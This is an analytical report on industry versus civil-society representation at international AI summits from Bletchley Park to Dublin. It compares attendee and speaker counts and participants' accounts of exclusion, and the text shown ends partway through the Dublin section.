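# Corporate lobbying and civil-society representation at international AI summits

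## The AI summits and the groups that take part

Since 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. A fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. Presidents and ministers attend, along with company executives, researchers and campaign groups. A handful of private companies build the most capable AI systems, so governments need their cooperation for almost any agreement about those systems. Critics say the companies have far too much influence over the summits. They make three claims: that industry outnumbers civil society, most visibly at Paris in February 2025; that this imbalance shapes the agendas and the agreed texts; and that the summits have come to resemble the yearly UN climate conferences (COPs), which oil and gas lobbyists attend in large numbers. Each claim needs its own test,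 because industry could outnumber everyone else at a summit and still not change the declaration.

### Four summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government held the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. It covered "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and its possible dangers. The government wanted a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives who had already thought about the subject, according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Matt Clifford, an investor and one of the main planners, expected about 100 people, split roughly among ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He pointed out that this would make the summit far smaller than a COP, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Scientific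 American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* puts the figure at about 150.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to keep working together on AI safety. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed to a further statement on safety testing, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a policy paper that Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote before the Paris meeting.

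South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its official purpose widened from safety to include innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair spread of AI's benefits. The leaders met online on the first day, and the hosts invited selected industry leaders to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ministers met in person the next day, joined by figures from industry, academia and civil society, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The official descriptions therefore include companies on both days, but civil society only on the second, when the leaders did not meet.

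At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia separately made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they promised to present by the Paris summit their plans for managing the risks of their models.

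France changed the scale and subject of the summits with its AI Action Summit, which it co-chaired with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its five themes were AI that serves the public, changes to jobs, culture and innovation, whether people can trust AI, and how countries should govern it together. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries and described a turn away from safety and towards the adoption of AI. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised "over a thousand private sector and civil society representatives". This figure combines the two groups, so it does not show the balance between them.

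CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final statement, but the copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 60. The United States and Britain did not sign.

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Indian officials reported about 600,000 people in person and over 900,000 online views (Digital India, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). It was also the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation (Alanoca and Okolo, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, 2026). The 600,000 therefore includes members of the general public and is not directly comparable with the 100 at Bletchley, which was a closed meeting.

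When the summit closed, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). By early March, the Indian ministry put the figure at 92, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). AI companies again made their own voluntary commitments. One is to work together to produce evidence on how people use AI and how that affects jobs and skills, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

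The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

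### How a summit works

The AI summits have no founding treaty or charter. Most large international conferences grow out of an existing institution. The UN climate convention, for example, created the secretariat that now organises the COPs. Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI summits instead began as meetings with no organisation to run them. The host government sets the agenda and decides whom to invite, and the focus has mostly followed the host's national priorities. This had not changed by March 2026, when Hickok, Mohan and colleagues described the series in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) as an ad hoc arrangement with no governing framework, central secretariat or formal way to check whether commitments are kept.

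The summits have no standing accreditation rule that a rights group or trade association could meet to earn a place at every one. India accredited civil society sessions for its own event, but that procedure doesn't bind later hosts, so each group has to seek a place from each host government anew.

Summit hosts take outside advice. France had a steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and more than 800 people from companies, research and non-profits joined contact groups that met from the summer of 2024. IEU Monitoring (2025) puts the steering committee at about 40 countries and institutions, along with academics, companies and civil society. India also set up working groups. In Switzerland, much of the early discussion was by invitation. The findings in GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping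 Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) come partly from an invite-only roundtable on 1 April 2026. Two Swiss officials and the founder of the ICT4Peace foundation moderated the roundtable, whose participants came from government, academia, industry and civil society.

Governments then negotiate the declaration among themselves. Before the New Delhi summit, the Council of the EU (2026), where member states' governments meet, received a revised draft with placeholder letters for the endorsing countries' names. The Paris statement opens by mentioning participants from civil society, the private sector and research, but its listed signatories are all countries or regional bodies. None of these declarations is legally binding. The New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". Because governments often want to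 change companies' own conduct, hosts collect separate promises from companies, which gives them a second way to influence the results.

The word "summit" covers several different gatherings, and the size of the event depends on which of them one counts. Paris had the fullest set:

- The main programme is the part that the host government runs. In Paris it began on 10 February with a forum at the Grand Palais for officials, businesses, researchers, campaigners, artists and journalists.
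- The leaders' session is for heads of state and government, with a few outsiders at most. In Paris it filled the plenary on 11 February.
- A business day brings companies together with investors. The Paris one took place on 11 February at Station F, a campus for start-ups.
- Side events are meetings that other organisers hold around the summit, with or without official recognition. Paris had about 100.

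Sources differ on whether the Business Day was part of the summit. The French Foreign Ministry described it as "in the margins of the Summit", while France Digitale, its co-organiser, called it an invitation-only part of the official programme in *Business Day* (2025). Maddyness, a start-up news site, reported that more than 3,000 people were due to attend, about three times the usual figure for the summit itself. Including the Business Day therefore makes the summit look far more corporate.

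### Industry, civil society and the cases in between

In this report, "industry" means companies and the business associations that represent them. "Civil society" means non-profit campaign, rights, consumer and community groups. Academics and trade unions belong to neither category, because a university researcher need not represent anybody and a union represents its members as workers. Official sources often merge some of these groups, and in those cases only a combined figure is available.

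Lobbying is communication meant to influence a public decision, whether or not the law requires anyone to register it. A chief executive who argues against a rule over dinner with a minister is lobbying, and so is a rights group that sends the same minister a draft paragraph. Corporate capture, a much stronger charge, is the process by which public bodies come to act for the companies they oversee instead of for the public. Scientific American used the related term "regulatory capture" more loosely, to describe powerful companies playing a disproportionate part in shaping official policy. A hall full of executives is already close to capture in this loose sense, but in the strict sense it is only a reason to look at what the public bodies did next.

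"Multistakeholder" describes a process in which companies, civil society and academics take part alongside governments. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021) gave much the same list. The term does not specify what the participants may decide, so the Paris signatories could praise a "multi-stakeholder" approach in a text that only governments and regional bodies signed.

Real organisations can be hard to sort into these categories. The list of confirmed organisations in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) puts academia and civil society under a single heading. That heading covers universities and rights groups, but also the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body. It also includes Cohere for AI, which was the research arm of Cohere, a company listed under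 industry, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded.

British officials also made the opposite mistake, listing Apollo Research and EleutherAI with industry although both were non-profit research groups at the time. They listed the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, with academia and civil society at Bletchley, but six months later it was among the companies in the participants list of the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Such a reclassification can raise the count of industry participants even if the institute itself has barely changed.

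Think tanks raise a different difficulty, because whether one that takes company money should count as independent depends on how much it takes and for what, and an attendance list shows neither. Brookings, a Washington think tank on the Bletchley list, describes its funders only as "a diverse array" at the foot of Alanoca and Okolo's article.

Individuals are no easier to classify. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun was both a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta. The Paris summit's envoy for innovation and culture wrote about the event on Station F's website, addressing "our community", so the same person spoke for the organisers and for a start-up campus. The literature on the summits has the same overlaps. Velasco and colleagues' paper, which recommends that the leading AI companies join the core group at future summits, has 30 authors, two of whom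 worked at Google DeepMind. Hickok and colleagues' article has four authors, two of whom help to run the Global Network Initiative, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with academics and human rights groups. They still complain that companies are too prominent, which suggests that company ties are worth disclosing but do not determine what a person will argue.

Trade unions cause no such trouble in the two British lists, for the simple reason that neither list contains one.

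### Attending, speaking and influencing

The evidence for attendance is a guest list or an official total, and both have limits. The British lists name organisations but don't give the number of people each one sent, so a company with six delegates is listed the same way as a charity with one. Listed organisations also don't necessarily get a seat in the leaders' discussions. Dozens of universities and non-profits went to Bletchley, but Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was "one of three civil society representatives at the summit table", according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. In the statement published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, the signatories, who were themselves guests, warned that only a small subset of the groups working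 on AI had been invited, and that their own views were those of "a limited few".

The evidence on speaking comes from the official programme, and the usual unit is the speaking slot, meaning one named person's place on that programme. Slots are easy to count but are a rather crude measure, since a president's keynote and a few minutes on a late panel each count as one. Measuring speaking time properly would require the length of each contribution, and finding out whether anyone important heard it would require a record of who was in the room.

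Influence is harder to document than attendance. Showing that a company or campaign group changed a summit requires evidence such as successive drafts of the declaration, records of meetings with the officials who wrote it, or testimony from people who negotiated it. A group can influence a summit without attending, by persuading the host ministry months earlier. A group that speaks at the summit may still have no influence. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society onto panels but largely keep it out of agenda-setting and decisions.

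A match between a summit's agenda and what companies wanted does not prove that lobbying shaped the agenda, because the host may have wanted the same thing. France hoped its summit would attract money to its AI sector, and it announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion there. A government with that aim would probably have drawn up a business-friendly programme even without lobbying.

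## Counts of attendees, speakers and sessions

Hardly anyone has counted whether industry outnumbers civil society at the AI summits, and those who have did not all count the same thing. British officials listed the organisations at Bletchley Park, Indian campaigners sorted the New Delhi sessions by organiser, and a writer on technology policy counted speaking slots at a Dublin event outside the series. The shares are also calculated from different totals, and swapping one reasonable total for another can change industry's share by fifteen percentage points.

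### Paris

Paris is the critics' main example but has the least numerical evidence. The claim about its speakers comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. As leaders and chief executives headed to the summit in February 2025, EFF wrote that among the speakers "industry representatives notably outnumber civil society leaders". It gave no figures and did not say how it had classified the speakers, so the ratio could have been two to one or fifteen to one. The comparison leaves out ministers and academics, so it doesn't give industry's share of the programme. EFF made no claim about the audience.

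No complete official list of the Paris speakers or participants appears to be public, and no independent count seems to exist, so the only indication of numbers behind the charge against Paris is the word "notably". The charge is probably true of the speakers, because EFF was describing an agenda that other people could check at the time, but nobody has shown how lopsided the programme was.

EFF's one testable claim is that the main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. This is a count of panels by subject and doesn't show who spoke, since a panel made up entirely of executives could have discussed either topic.

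The size of the audience is uncertain. According to a page by AI for Good, the AI programme of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society attended the first day. The French government had promised slightly more, not counting officials. Both figures combine companies with civil society, so the corporate share of the audience can't be worked out from them.

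According to a French presidency text reproduced by IEU Monitoring, preparations for the Paris summit included five civil society meetings, which more than 500 organisations attended. This appears to be the only Paris figure for civil society alone, and there is no equivalent for companies. It may count organisations more than once if they attended several meetings. The same text reports more than 700 participants in the contact groups, but does not separate companies, researchers and non-profits. The presidency said the groups' members were listed on the summit's website, so someone could have sorted them into these categories.

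Any count for the Paris summit also depends on which events are included. The Business Day would shift almost any total towards companies, and a conference on 6 and 7 February would shift it towards academics. The conference's host, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, presented it as the summit's "scientific days" in *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The side events are also hard to separate from the official ones, because the French government organised some of them, according to CSIS.

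### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Bletchley does have an official list, and industry is not the largest group on it. The UK government named 120 organisations under four headings:

- academia and civil society: 46
- industry and related organisations: 40
- governments, leaving out the British hosts: 27
- multilateral organisations, such as the UN and the OECD: 7

Industry accounted for a third of the list, and for 40 of the 86 names (47%) that were not governments or multilateral organisations.

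Taking the universities out of the joint category shifts the balance towards industry. Of the category's 46 names, 24 are universities and their institutes, learned academies such as the Royal Society, or academic research centres such as the Alan Turing Institute. Four more are the hard-to-classify cases from the previous section: a British government research funder, an African Union commission, the research arm of Cohere and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. That leaves 18 civil society organisations, a generous count that includes several think tanks, a large grant-maker (Open Philanthropy) and the Partnership on AI. Adding Apollo Research and EleutherAI, the two non-profits that officials had put under industry, brings civil society to 20 organisations, against 38 industry bodies.

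The same official page therefore supports saying either that industry was in a minority at Bletchley or that it outnumbered civil society by almost two to one. Both statements are accurate, and the difference depends mainly on how universities are classified.

According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), 20 of the 40 industry bodies on the attendee list had their headquarters in the United States. Thirty-four of the 40 were technology companies, and the other six included trade bodies such as techUK. UKTN classed 18 of the technology companies as large, established firms and 16 as start-ups or scale-ups. By that classification, large technology companies made up 15% of all the names on the list, though this share may be a poor measure of their influence.

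The list counts organisations, so some institutions appear more than once. Google and Google DeepMind have separate entries, and Oxford has three, for the university, its Internet Institute and its Blavatnik School of Government. Large delegations are unlikely, because if the attendance estimates of 100 to 150 people are right, most of the 120 organisations can have sent only one person. The estimate of 100, which Alanoca and Okolo repeat, is too low to be a full headcount unless some of the listed organisations did not attend.

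The UK government published a similar list for Seoul, with 20 governments and three multilateral organisations. This list includes Britain, so the comparable number of governments fell from 28 at Bletchley to 20 at Seoul. Comparisons of the industry categories are less reliable because the Technology Innovation Institute appears under different headings in the two lists.

### New Delhi

The best figures for New Delhi are on who organised the sessions. Gupta (2026) reported an analysis of the summit's 793 public events in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, published the day before the summit opened. Apar Gupta is a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, or roughly 320. These bodies included national ministries and agencies, as well as the IT departments of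 states such as Goa, Odisha and Telangana. Multinational companies and industry associations organised another 35%, or roughly 280.

These percentages don't show who spoke, since a ministry can fill its panel with executives and a company can invite its critics. Gupta did not break down the remaining 25% or so, which presumably covers universities, international organisations, think tanks and anyone else who was neither an Indian public body nor a company, as well as civil society. Some universities may instead be in the 40%, because the article groups "aligned technical and academic institutions" with the government. If sessions run jointly by a ministry and a company were counted in both groups, the two percentages overlap and the remainder is larger than 25%. Gupta described participation by Indian civil society as "relatively sparse", which may well be right, but the breakdown of the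 793 events doesn't give a figure for it.

It isn't entirely clear which events the 793 include. Sinha (2026), in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, described what seems to be the same analysis, attributed it to the Internet Freedom Foundation, and wrote that it covered both the official programme and the side events. If so, the percentages describe the whole week in New Delhi, and industry's share of the main programme could be higher or lower.

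Gupta also reported that, in a "rough keyword analysis", words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" saturated the agenda, while "human rights", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly absent from the titles of high-level plenaries. This is suggestive, but the first finding covers the whole agenda and the second only plenary titles. The article gives no frequencies for either set of words.

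One event in New Delhi shows how far the organisers and sponsors of a session can differ from the people in the room. On 17 February the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held an official satellite event, with Google, Amazon and Airbnb among the sponsors. Sorting it by organiser would be difficult, because one host was part of a law university and the other has technology companies among its members. The participants are easier to sort. According to the organisers' own breakdown, in the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, they were:

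- civil society: 144
- foundations: 55
- government: 46
- industry and industry associations: 42
- academia: 36
- think tanks, international and standards bodies, the press and others: 37

Civil society therefore outnumbered industry by more than three to one. The breakdown covers 360 people and omits at least 40, since the organisers put attendance at over 400. The Global Network Initiative and its partner had worked for this balance, and they helped 52 civil society leaders attend the summit. The few hundred people at this satellite event were a small fraction of the 600,000 visitors that Indian officials reported. The organisers wrote that the main proceedings had largely lacked the conversations held at their civil society forum the day before.

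### Dublin and the choice of denominator

The most exact count of speakers is for a summit outside the series, the one-day International AI Summit that the Irish government held on 14 October 2026 as part of Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda a few days beforehand. Company executives and business groups had 37, politicians had seven (three European commissioners, the Taoiseach, who is the Irish prime minister, and three of the Taoiseach's ministers), and a trade unionist had one. Civil society and academics had none.

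Business therefore held 37 of 45 slots, or 82%. That seems to leave nearly a fifth of the programme for other voices, but almost all of the fifth is government, and politicians would have opened a government's own conference whatever the rest of the day looked like. Taking out their seven slots leaves 38 for everyone else:

37 ÷ 45 = 82% of all slots

37 ÷ (45 − 7) = 37 ÷ 38 = 97% of non-government slots

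Both percentages are correct. The 82% is business's share of everyone on the agenda. The 97% is its share of the non-government speakers the Irish government chose, so it is the better figure for judging how the host treated companies compared with other outsiders. The 82% also depends on the number of politicians. If the organisers had doubled that number to 14, business's share of all slots would have fallen to 71% even if no campaigners had been added, while its share of non-government slots would have stayed at 97%.

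Industry had 37 places on the Dublin agenda and civil society had none, which supports the critics' claim that industry outnumbers civil society. The trade unionist was added late, after unions complained. Without that slot, business would have had every non-government place on the agenda.

The summit's website, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026), provides a rough check on Carolan's figure. Before the event, it listed 22 company executives and two commissioners as speakers, with more names to follow, and three Irish ministers as conveners. Executives made up 81% of these 27 people, which is very close to Carolan's figure, and the other five were politicians.

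The business attendees on the list include executives from OpenAI and Microsoft, but also the heads of the airline Ryanair, the food company Kerry Group and the contractor Mercury Engineering. The share of AI developers is therefore lower than the 82% for business as a whole. An airline that buys AI tools may well want different rules from a company that sells them.

The business share of speakers also depends on whether chairs and introducers are counted. In a same-day dispatch, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, Carolan (2026) reported that Ireland's minister of state for AI introduced the morning's keynote speaker, Brad Smith of Microsoft. Mairead McGuinness, a former European commissioner, chaired a discussion with executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson and asked them what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. McGuinness doesn't fit any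 of the eight non-business slots, so the count seems to have left out chairs, or at least this one. Adding a slot for her would lower the business share only slightly, to 80%, but counting moderators could change the share much more at a summit with many moderated panels.

### A second-hand figure from AI for Good

Geneva, which will host the next summit in the series, already hosts the ITU's annual AI for Good summit. Alanoca and Okolo wrote that almost half of the speakers at the 2025 edition came from technology companies. The figure almost certainly comes from Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, but Alanoca and Okolo left out two qualifications.

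Abeba Birhane, a researcher on AI accountability, used the event's website to classify the 82 people who spoke on the Centre Stage, its most prominent platform. Of these, 37 came from industry (45.1%), five from academia (6.1%) and three from civil society (3.7%). The count excludes anyone who spoke only elsewhere at the event. The industry category includes Meta, Microsoft and Amazon but may also include companies outside the technology sector.

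That leaves 37 speakers whom Birhane did not assign to a group, presumably mostly government and UN officials. If all of them were officials, industry's share of the non-government speakers would be 37 of 45, or 82%. If none were, it would stay at 45%. These figures are easy to confuse with Dublin's because they happen to involve the same numbers. In Dublin, 37 of 45 slots (82%) went to business, while at AI for Good, 37 of 82 speakers (45%) came from industry.

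The count appears in an angry article about a dispute between Birhane and the organisers, who had demanded changes to the slides for Birhane's keynote two hours before it began. The dispute helps to explain why the count was made, but it is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, which anyone could have checked against the website.

### What the counts leave out

The table compares the usable figures. For every event, the last column leaves out governments and, where the categories allow, international bodies, as in the Dublin example. Paris has no row because no published figure for it gives both industry and civil society separately.

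| Event and source | Unit | Industry | Civil society | Industry's share of the rest once governments are out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 (UK government) | 120 organisations | 33% | about 15%, without academia | 47% |
| AI for Good, 2025 (Birhane) | 82 Centre Stage speakers | 45% | 4% | between 45% and 82% |
| New Delhi, 2026 (Gupta) | 793 events, by organiser | 35% | unknown | about 58%, if no session counts twice |
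| New Delhi satellite event, 2026 (Global Network Initiative) | 360 participants | 12% | 40% | 14% |
| Dublin, 2026 (Carolan) | 45 speaking slots | 82% | 0% | 97% |

The 33% for 2023 and the 82% for 2026 can't show a shift towards corporate control, because one counts names on a guest list, the other counts slots on an agenda, and Dublin was never part of the summit series. Measuring a trend would require counts in the same unit from every summit, and no such set seems to exist.

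The events in the table are also a biased sample. Birhane had fallen out with the organisers, Gupta runs a rights group, and Carolan founded a campaign organisation. The count for the one event where civil society was the largest group comes from its organisers, who had worked for that result. Nobody has much reason to count a fairly balanced conference, so the typical event is probably more balanced than the published figures suggest.

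Most people who attend a summit never appear on the agenda. The Irish organisers expected about 1,500 guests, all by invitation, and had not published the guest list when Carolan wrote. The 45 slots therefore cover about 3% of the expected guests. The rest could have had a very different make-up, and for someone who wanted to speak privately with a commissioner, attending as a guest may have been more useful than a place on a panel.

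Counts also treat unequal slots as equal. In Dublin the trade unionist shared ten minutes with Technology Ireland, an employers' group, but that slot counts as much as Brad Smith's keynote. Timing matters too. According to Hickok and colleagues, civil society had sessions on the main agenda in New Delhi but could not attend on the day when heads of state and senior executives were there. Gupta pointed out that company bosses had their own "CEO Roundtable" while campaigners had nothing of similar rank, but such a meeting is only one entry in a count of 793 events.

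Even a complete count of speakers at the Paris summit might not show who influenced its final statement. *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), a commentary from the digital research group DFRLab, describes governments meeting behind closed doors on the second day and writing the statement without outside input. If that is right, neither the companies nor the campaigners on the first day's panels took part in the drafting, however many of each there were.

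Nobody has agreed what a fair share would be. The nearest thing to a target in the series is Matt Clifford's plan for Bletchley, reported by UKTN, which was a rough four-way split with about a quarter for civil society. Measured by organisations, Bletchley missed that target, with industry at a third and civil society at about 15%. The same split would have given civil society 11 of the 45 slots at Dublin. But it was one planner's idea for a small meeting, and no host has a duty to follow it. Dublin, where industry outnumbered civil society 37 to nil, would also fail a rule of equal numbers for the two groups, as would the satellite event in New Delhi, where civil society outnumbered industry 144 to 42.

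## Participants' accounts of access and exclusion

A guest list shows who was admitted to a summit, but not who asked for an invitation without getting one, or how much work it took to get one. Evidence of this comes from open letters, press statements and first-hand reports. It consists largely of complaints, since organisations that are happy with their invitations have little reason to say so publicly. The most credible accounts are those that go against what the writer's position would lead readers to expect. Several guests complained about the guest list, and one of the AI industry's harshest critics praised the range of people in Paris.

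### Bletchley Park: a short list and an open letter

In October 2023, about two weeks before the summit, a British non-profit called The Citizens asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology who would attend. The department replied that "we do not confirm attendees this far in advance" and called this entirely normal, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. The government later published its list of 120 organisations. The initial secrecy still did some harm, because a group can hardly argue for a place on a list it hasn't seen, and groups had at most two weeks to do so after the list was published.

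On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the campaign group Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main federation of British unions, released an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The signatories objected that the "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised" and called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wanted the people most exposed to harm from AI to have an equal seat at the table. The letter is usually credited to more than 100 organisations, but Connected by Data's announcement also describes the signatories as "organisations, experts and campaigners", so some were individuals.

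The unions had the strongest case, because the official attendee list included no union. Those that signed the letter included the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. The complaint about civil society is less clear-cut, because the list included about 18 civil society organisations, and the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, had a place at the summit.

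Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reports that Matt Clifford, on the government's side, attributed the limit of 100 guests to the small venue. The venue's size explains the limit, but not why the list included 40 industry bodies and no unions.

Sunak's reasons for choosing the summit's subject better explain who was invited. In a speech on 26 October, he said that people need not lose sleep over existential risks from AI for now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if those risks came about. The summit's priority was therefore a first international statement on those risks, which made the companies building the most capable models obvious guests. The letter's signatories wanted a summit about other things, such as workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers profiled by postcode. Unions would have been obvious guests at such a summit,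 but a bigger venue would not have settled the disagreement over its subject.

Groups without an invitation to the summit could attend events in London, though these did not give campaigners the audience of ministers requested in the letter. The AI Fringe, a series of events from 30 October to 3 November, aimed to complement the summit and give a platform to communities historically left out of such discussions. The three organisations behind the letter were also due to speak at an AI and Society Forum on the eve of the summit.

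### Paris: more campaigners, and still too few

Before the Paris summit, campaigners wrote a letter, which Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* reproduces, asking for open selection of civil society participants, a duty on organisers to respond to those participants' contributions, and funding for groups with little money. They acknowledged that the organisers had held a public consultation, but complained that officials typically listen to civil society only after making their decisions.

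The headline attributes this letter to more than 40 civil society organisations, but about 26 signed it. The list of 43 names includes 13 people who signed as academics and two who signed as individuals, and two organisations appear twice. Only two of the organisations, Data Privacy Brasil and the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, come from Latin America, Africa or Asia. The letter is still good evidence of what European campaigners wanted, but groups from poorer countries had little part in it.

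France consulted outsiders more widely than Britain had, but Hickok and colleagues judged that its steering committee and working groups had "variable impact" and that access to the main summit remained restricted. DFRLab wrote that any civil society organisation would have found it extremely difficult to get a ticket, and that governments did not deal directly with any outsiders on the first day.

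Access Now (2025), a digital rights organisation that attended the main summit along with some of its partners, mostly from the EU, made a similar complaint in *AI Action Summit: a missed opportunity for human-rights centered AI governance*. It regretted that the organisers had invited only a few civil society groups, especially from the "global majority", a term for the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live. It also thought the organisers had favoured speakers from technology companies. Access Now had little to gain from this criticism, since it already had a place and might want another at the next summit. It was not hostile to the event either, since it thanked the French government for convening it and welcomed Current AI, a new fund for public-interest projects.

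As the summit opened, Amnesty International (2025) published a statement by Damini Satija, who directs its technology and human rights programme, calling civil society's participation in the main agenda "wholly inadequate". Because of this timing, the statement is evidence about the summit's invitations and programme, not about what happened during the sessions.

Other participants were fairly pleased. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open copyright licences, was an official participant and spoke on a panel about international AI governance. In *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society’s (Possible) Impact*, it described "a welcome diversity of civil society voices on panels and in workshops". Many other organisations had told its staff that the tone was very different from the British and Korean summits. Creative Commons didn't claim to have attended the negotiations or helped shape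 the declaration. It also counted major philanthropic foundations as part of civil society, which makes the contingent appear larger and much wealthier than if only campaign groups were counted.

Abeba Birhane, who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, also gave a favourable account, although Birhane is generally critical of the technology industry. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane, who had been on a panel at the Paris summit, called it progress in the right direction, "with a diverse participation pool". Birhane praised only the range of participants and the themes, and thought the discussions hardly touched on concentrated corporate power, state surveillance or military AI.

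Both sets of accounts are probably right, because they make different comparisons. Creative Commons and Birhane were comparing Paris with Bletchley and Seoul, and campaigners were plentiful by that standard. Access Now was comparing campaigners with companies at the same event.

Birhane had a much worse time later in 2025 at AI for Good, in the dispute over the keynote slides. The ITU runs the event and answers to its member governments, which may explain some caution about what appears on its main stage, but not why the demand for changes came only two hours before the talk. At that point a speaker can do little except agree, refuse and risk the slot, or withdraw, so even a keynote invitation doesn't guarantee control over the talk.

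### New Delhi: open to everyone except on one day

India admitted far more people to its summit than any earlier host, with open registration and accredited civil society sessions. It also set up expert groups that outsiders could join.

Official recognition still took a lot of work. From March 2025 to February 2026, the Global Network Initiative and its university partner in Delhi pressed Indian officials to include civil society and academics. They held seven preparatory events, in cities from Oslo to Buenos Aires, and the government accredited four of them. They also joined two of the expert groups and helped shape a set of voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. The Delhi partner already had a relationship with the Indian government, which a small rights group from a country such as Kenya would not have had. Because the two organisers are describing their own project, they may overstate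 their influence on officials, but the official status of their events is documented.

Campaigners still could not attend on the day of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, when the heads of state and senior executives were there. Hickok and colleagues, who reported the exclusion, give no official reason for it. Security is a likely reason, since a few dozen chief executives are easier to vet than a crowd of campaigners, and a host with so many heads of state in one building would want few other people there. But the host could have vetted a few dozen campaigners too, and the exclusion left companies as the only outside group with access to the leaders.

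Hickok and colleagues wrote that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". A group that attends as a favour, without an agreed right to be there, has nothing to appeal to if it objects to the closed day.

### Dublin: the unions get in

The dispute over the invitation-only summit in Dublin is the best documented, because several people who sought invitations or changes to the programme published their requests with dates.

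The first account came from a public body, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC). On 17 April it wrote to the enterprise department, which was organising the summit, to ask that the programme include fundamental rights. IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026) was friendly and began by welcoming the event. The commission's director wrote again on 15 June. In *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*, Malone (2026) told the department that the commission had received no reply, and that the details on the new website mentioned trustworthy AI but showed no sign of any discussion of rights.

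Between the two letters, the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) published its own description of the summit. The minister, Peter Burke, presented it as a chance to discuss how AI could "supercharge" the competitiveness of Ireland and the EU and show off the country's AI businesses. The department may have had nothing against the commission, but a session on discrimination had no obvious place in an event with that purpose, much as unions had no obvious place at Bletchley.

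Niamh Smyth, the minister responsible for AI, had said that people from government, industry and research would discuss the future of AI in the workplace. On 16 July, the Financial Services Union (2026), which represents bank staff, pointed out that this left out employees and asked Smyth to invite trade unions at once. In early September, the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) told its members that the summit still had no worker representatives.

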